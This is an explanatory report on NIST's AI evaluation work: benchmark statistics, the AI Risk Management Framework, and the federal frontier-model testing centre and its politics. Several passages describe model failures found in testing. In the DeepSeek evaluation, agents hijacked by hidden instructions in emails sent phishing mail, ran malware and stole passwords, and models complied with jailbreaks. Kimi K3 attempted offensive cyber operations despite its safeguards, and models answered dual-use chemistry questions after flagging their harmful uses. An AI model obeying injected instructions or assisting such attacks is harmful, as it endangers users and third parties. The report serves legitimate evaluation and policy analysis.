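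Most language models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, which adds a second source of uncertainty. If evaluators ask each of n questions k times, the variance of the average score is (B + W/k)/n. B is the variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and W is the variance between attempts at the same question. More attempts reduce only the W/k term. With 200 questions, B = 0.12 and W = 0.04, asking each question five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.5. Reducing it below 2.4 would require more questions, however many times each one is asked.

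The team's main proposal was to analyse results with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability pᵢ that the AI model answers question i correctly follows this equation:

ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = β + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. β is the model's ability, which is the same for every question. uᵢ measures how easy question i is, and is negative for a hard one. The equation treats the uᵢ as random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation σ. "Mixed" means that the equation combines a fixed quantity, β, with a random one, uᵢ.

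For example, if β is 2, the model has an 88 per cent chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly. For a harder question with a uᵢ of −2, the chance falls to 50 per cent. Generalized accuracy is the average chance over the whole bell curve, which comes to about 78 per cent if σ is also 2. It is below 88 per cent because hard questions lower the chance by more than easy questions raise it.

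Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a test of knowledge in several languages. The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but usually had narrower margins of error.

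It also revealed patterns that average scores hide. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83 per cent on both a table-reading task and a logical fallacies task. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong each time, but were more likely to answer a fallacy question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A developer can study the table questions that a model keeps failing, but erratic answers are harder to fix.

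The narrower margins depend on stronger assumptions, such as the bell curve for difficulty, and the method provides some ways to check them. A larger problem is that benchmark questions are seldom a random sample. Writers choose them because they are hard, easy to grade or available. The 5.5-point margin in the example covers only the chance involved in drawing a random sample of questions, not a biased choice of questions or contamination, so it can be small even when the score is badly wrong.

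### What accuracy leaves out

Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that its draft focused too much on capability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs that tested 14 frontier models as agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, with five attempts at each task. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might always fail the same 30 per cent of tasks, which its owner can then give to a person, or it might fail different tasks each time, so that the owner doesn't know which ones to check.

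The Princeton group wanted NIST to treat reliability as an aim in its own right, and divided it into four parts:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way each time
- robustness: whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions
- predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety: how much harm its failures do

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers called their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

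NIST's draft already mentioned robustness and repeated attempts, but treated the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The statistical method in AI 800-3 helps measure consistency by separating variation between questions from variation between attempts. It does not distinguish a badly formatted answer from a deleted database, though the deleted database matters far more to the person using the agent.

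The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations objected to what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different houses based on race. Automated scoring missed invented information and faulty prompts, and staff found them only by checking the raw data. The groups asked NIST to make testing for discrimination an explicit part of evaluations in areas such as housing, lending and employment, and to support new benchmarks for these areas. They wanted the tests to cover both different treatment of otherwise identical people and unequal results across groups.

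The letter shows that automated scoring can miss problems, but not how often, because it gives no error rates. The argument about choosing what to measure is stronger. The international network made a similar point in July, warning that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. NIST's face recognition study had also shown that averages can obscure large differences. The groups asked in places for NIST to require these tests, but AI 800-2 is a voluntary guide, so NIST could only recommend them.

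NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, and it appears not to have answered either objection publicly. The network's guide refers readers to the Princeton group's research but does not cover tests of agents.

### Testing AI in use

Other NIST projects go beyond automated benchmarks. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which NIST announced in 2024, combines ordinary model tests with red-teaming and field tests in which people use a system in realistic conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

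In August 2026, NIST proposed a general method for planning such combinations in a draft, AI 200-2. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage process for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The name combines TEVV with "athlon", as in "decathlon". The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the qualities the organisation wants to measure. A bank testing a customer-service chatbot might use a benchmark of common questions as one event and a trial with real customers as another, and both could provide data on accuracy.

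Organisations start with their objectives, then choose measurements. Corporate Compliance Insights welcomed this order as a way to keep assessments from becoming box-ticking exercises. But as with the TEVV zero draft, different organisations' results may not be comparable. The comment period closed on 6 October.

NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's performance on a task. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST had begun to use in place of "AI". A model's own test score can't measure uplift, because people may misunderstand good advice, trust bad advice or manage equally well with a search engine.

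Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial. Suppose 60 of 100 people succeed at a task with an AI model, and 45 of another 100 succeed with only a search engine. The estimated uplift is 15 points, but the 95 per cent margin of error is almost 14 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to almost 30. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 people in each group.

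## NIST's risk framework and its centre for testing frontier models

NIST did its AI work mainly under executive orders and its general mission until Congress wrote that work into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. Section 5301 directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, guidelines for testing AI systems and their training data for bias, and a framework for reducing the risks of AI. The 2016 task force had mentioned bias only as one of many qualities it wanted benchmarks to measure.

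Congress required the framework to be voluntary and gave NIST two years to develop it with companies, universities and other agencies. It also told NIST to keep the framework up to date. The law authorised about $390 million for NIST's AI work over five years, but Congress must appropriate the money in a separate spending law before NIST can use it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days late. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes it as a way to manage AI's risks while getting the most benefit from it. Any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can follow it. The work falls into four functions:

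- govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks, and set policies and training
- map: establish what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm
- measure: test the system for those risks and keep track of them
- manage: rank the risks, deal with the worst and prepare for failures

The measure function is closest to Strategy 6. An organisation chooses metrics, starting with those for the most serious risks, and writes down any risk it can't measure. It tests the system in conditions similar to real use and records the test data and tools. People who didn't build the system help assess it. The tests cover reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy, bias and environmental impact. After release, the organisation keeps monitoring the system, collects feedback from the people it affects and checks whether its metrics still work.

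An employer that uses AI to sort job applications might find that the software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 15 per cent of qualified women. Under the framework, its staff should record the gap, ask whether the test applicants resemble the real ones, and tell whoever decides whether to keep using the software. NIST leaves it to the organisation and any applicable laws to determine whether a 5-point gap is acceptable, so two employers could both follow the framework and make opposite decisions about the same product. This lets NIST offer one framework to every industry, but it also means that following the framework doesn't prove a system is safe.

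In July 2024, NIST added a supplement, called a profile, that applies the framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks, including invented facts and help with making weapons. The profile is voluntary too, but a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a legal defence if they substantially comply with the profile.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST appears not to have published a revised version by early December 2026, but it was still adding to the existing one. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

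### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The framework is advice for other organisations. In November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test the most capable models, known as frontier models. The institute made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It also wrote guidance for developers. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists a second draft on managing the risk of people deliberately misusing a model to cause harm, which was open for comment until March 2025.

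By then Trump had revoked Biden's order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff. A few days earlier, he had said that the government would check models but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

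Lutnick made the centre the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American AI with adversaries' AI, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. It was also to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Under the later Action Plan, it was also to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

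The second renaming changed much less than the first. In autumn 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same duties as in 2025.

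### How the centre tests models

Developers give the centre access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

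Developers often give evaluators versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A normal model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, which leaves the evaluator unable to tell whether it could have answered. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by bypassing them. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

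No developer has to submit a model or act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that the centre had only a peripheral role when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it seems to have tested Fable or Mythos days earlier. The article also noted that, in their safety documents for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the developers credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, but developers may not publish everything that a government tester tells them.

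The centre may have more influence over what the government buys. According to a NIST news list, it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a platform for federal agencies. This is one of the few concrete steps towards the 2016 idea of using procurement, although it involves testing products rather than writing standards into requests for proposals.

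### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

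| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best US model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more software and cybersecurity tasks |
| Cost | One US model performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35 per cent less on average |
| Agent hijacking | Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
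| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for US models |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as US models |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. The centre used one common jailbreaking technique.

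The jailbreaking result is the easiest to interpret because NIST's announcement gives both rates. It gives only a ratio for hijacking, which could mean rates of 12 per cent and 1 per cent, or 60 per cent and 5 per cent. That difference would matter to a company choosing a model. The cost result covers only one American model, so it doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper.

Lutnick concluded more broadly from the report that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. An agency with a duty to promote American AI has an interest in such a result, and outsiders can't repeat the private tests. But the centre has also published findings favourable to Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release in June 2026.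 The model matched an OpenAI model from six months earlier in overall ability and an Anthropic model from four months earlier in cyber ability.

The centre plotted overall ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 per cent. The scale allows comparisons over time even as new models replace those originally tested.

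### DualChem

Scale's DualChem benchmark tests a harder kind of safety judgement than the DeepSeek evaluation, which used overtly malicious requests. Its 600 questions are realistic chemistry problems, such as how to carry out a synthesis, that have both harmless and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, FedScoop reported, under a research agreement that Scale and the centre had announced in February 2025.

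Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and the models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

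The last finding is more useful for safety than the accuracy figures, because a high score could mean that a model can help chemists, poisoners or both. The benchmark also can't measure uplift, because it tests models alone. Scale kept the data private to prevent contamination.

### What the centre stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks for AI's cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in NIST's centre.

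Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd accepted that the NSA had an important role. There is a case for secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers could help attackers choose their tools. But Budd asked the officials to let the centre publish where possible, because open results help researchers and alert businesses to unsafe models.

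The halt was not complete at first. NIST released its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. Later that month, the centre and its British counterpart published a preliminary test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, made the narrower complaint that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. They cover capability and security but not political content, which had been a headline result for DeepSeek. The Action Plan's words "as appropriate" gave the centre some discretion to omit such results.

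The centre seems to have stopped releasing assessments of individual models, with the Kimi test in July apparently the last. NIST's news list showed no newer assessments in early December, although the list is incomplete and omits the one of GLM-5.2. The Associated Press was reporting by November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but this is too broad, because the centre published practices in the autumn for handling incidents during the training and testing of models, and issued its draft guide on measuring uplift on 24 November.

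### Money and independence

The Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year government loan, and put British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

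The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

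Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has never been independent of the executive branch, because it is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary answers to the president. But it could lose the practical freedom to test a model and report the result without asking politicians first.

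There is stronger evidence of political influence over the centre's publications and staffing than over its findings. Before the new reporting arrangement, the White House had already removed one director and reportedly restricted the centre's reports, but no one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. The centre could plausibly gain influence under the arrangement, because White House officials had made the main decisions about Mythos and Fable with little input from it. More money is less certain, since the centre's regular budget depends on Congress.

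### The House bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law under a third new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action, and the full House appears not to have voted on the bill by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

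The text of 16 June would keep testing voluntary and give the director no power to regulate. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the 2026 appropriation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment after the committee's chairman promised to work on the figure later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules.

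A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. The director would gain the right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The bill would do less about the halt in publication, because the director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and the bill would not protect a director from being dismissed for publishing something unwelcome. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

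### An independent clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argued that the government should oversee private auditors instead of relying on an agency to do all the testing, because recent Supreme Court decisions had weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Siegel Singh also told the Associated Press that nonpartisan experts should shape AI policy.

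A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each one. Assigning auditors addresses a conflict of interest. When a developer selects and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. An auditor assigned by the clearinghouse would risk much less by writing a harsh report.

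The proposal is weak where participation is voluntary, because a developer with something to hide has the least reason to join. Government oversight of the clearinghouse could also expose it to the political pressure that the centre faces, though fee income would make it less dependent on annual appropriations. Accreditation also needs agreed standards for what a competent audit involves, and NIST's planned standard on AI testing could eventually provide part of these.
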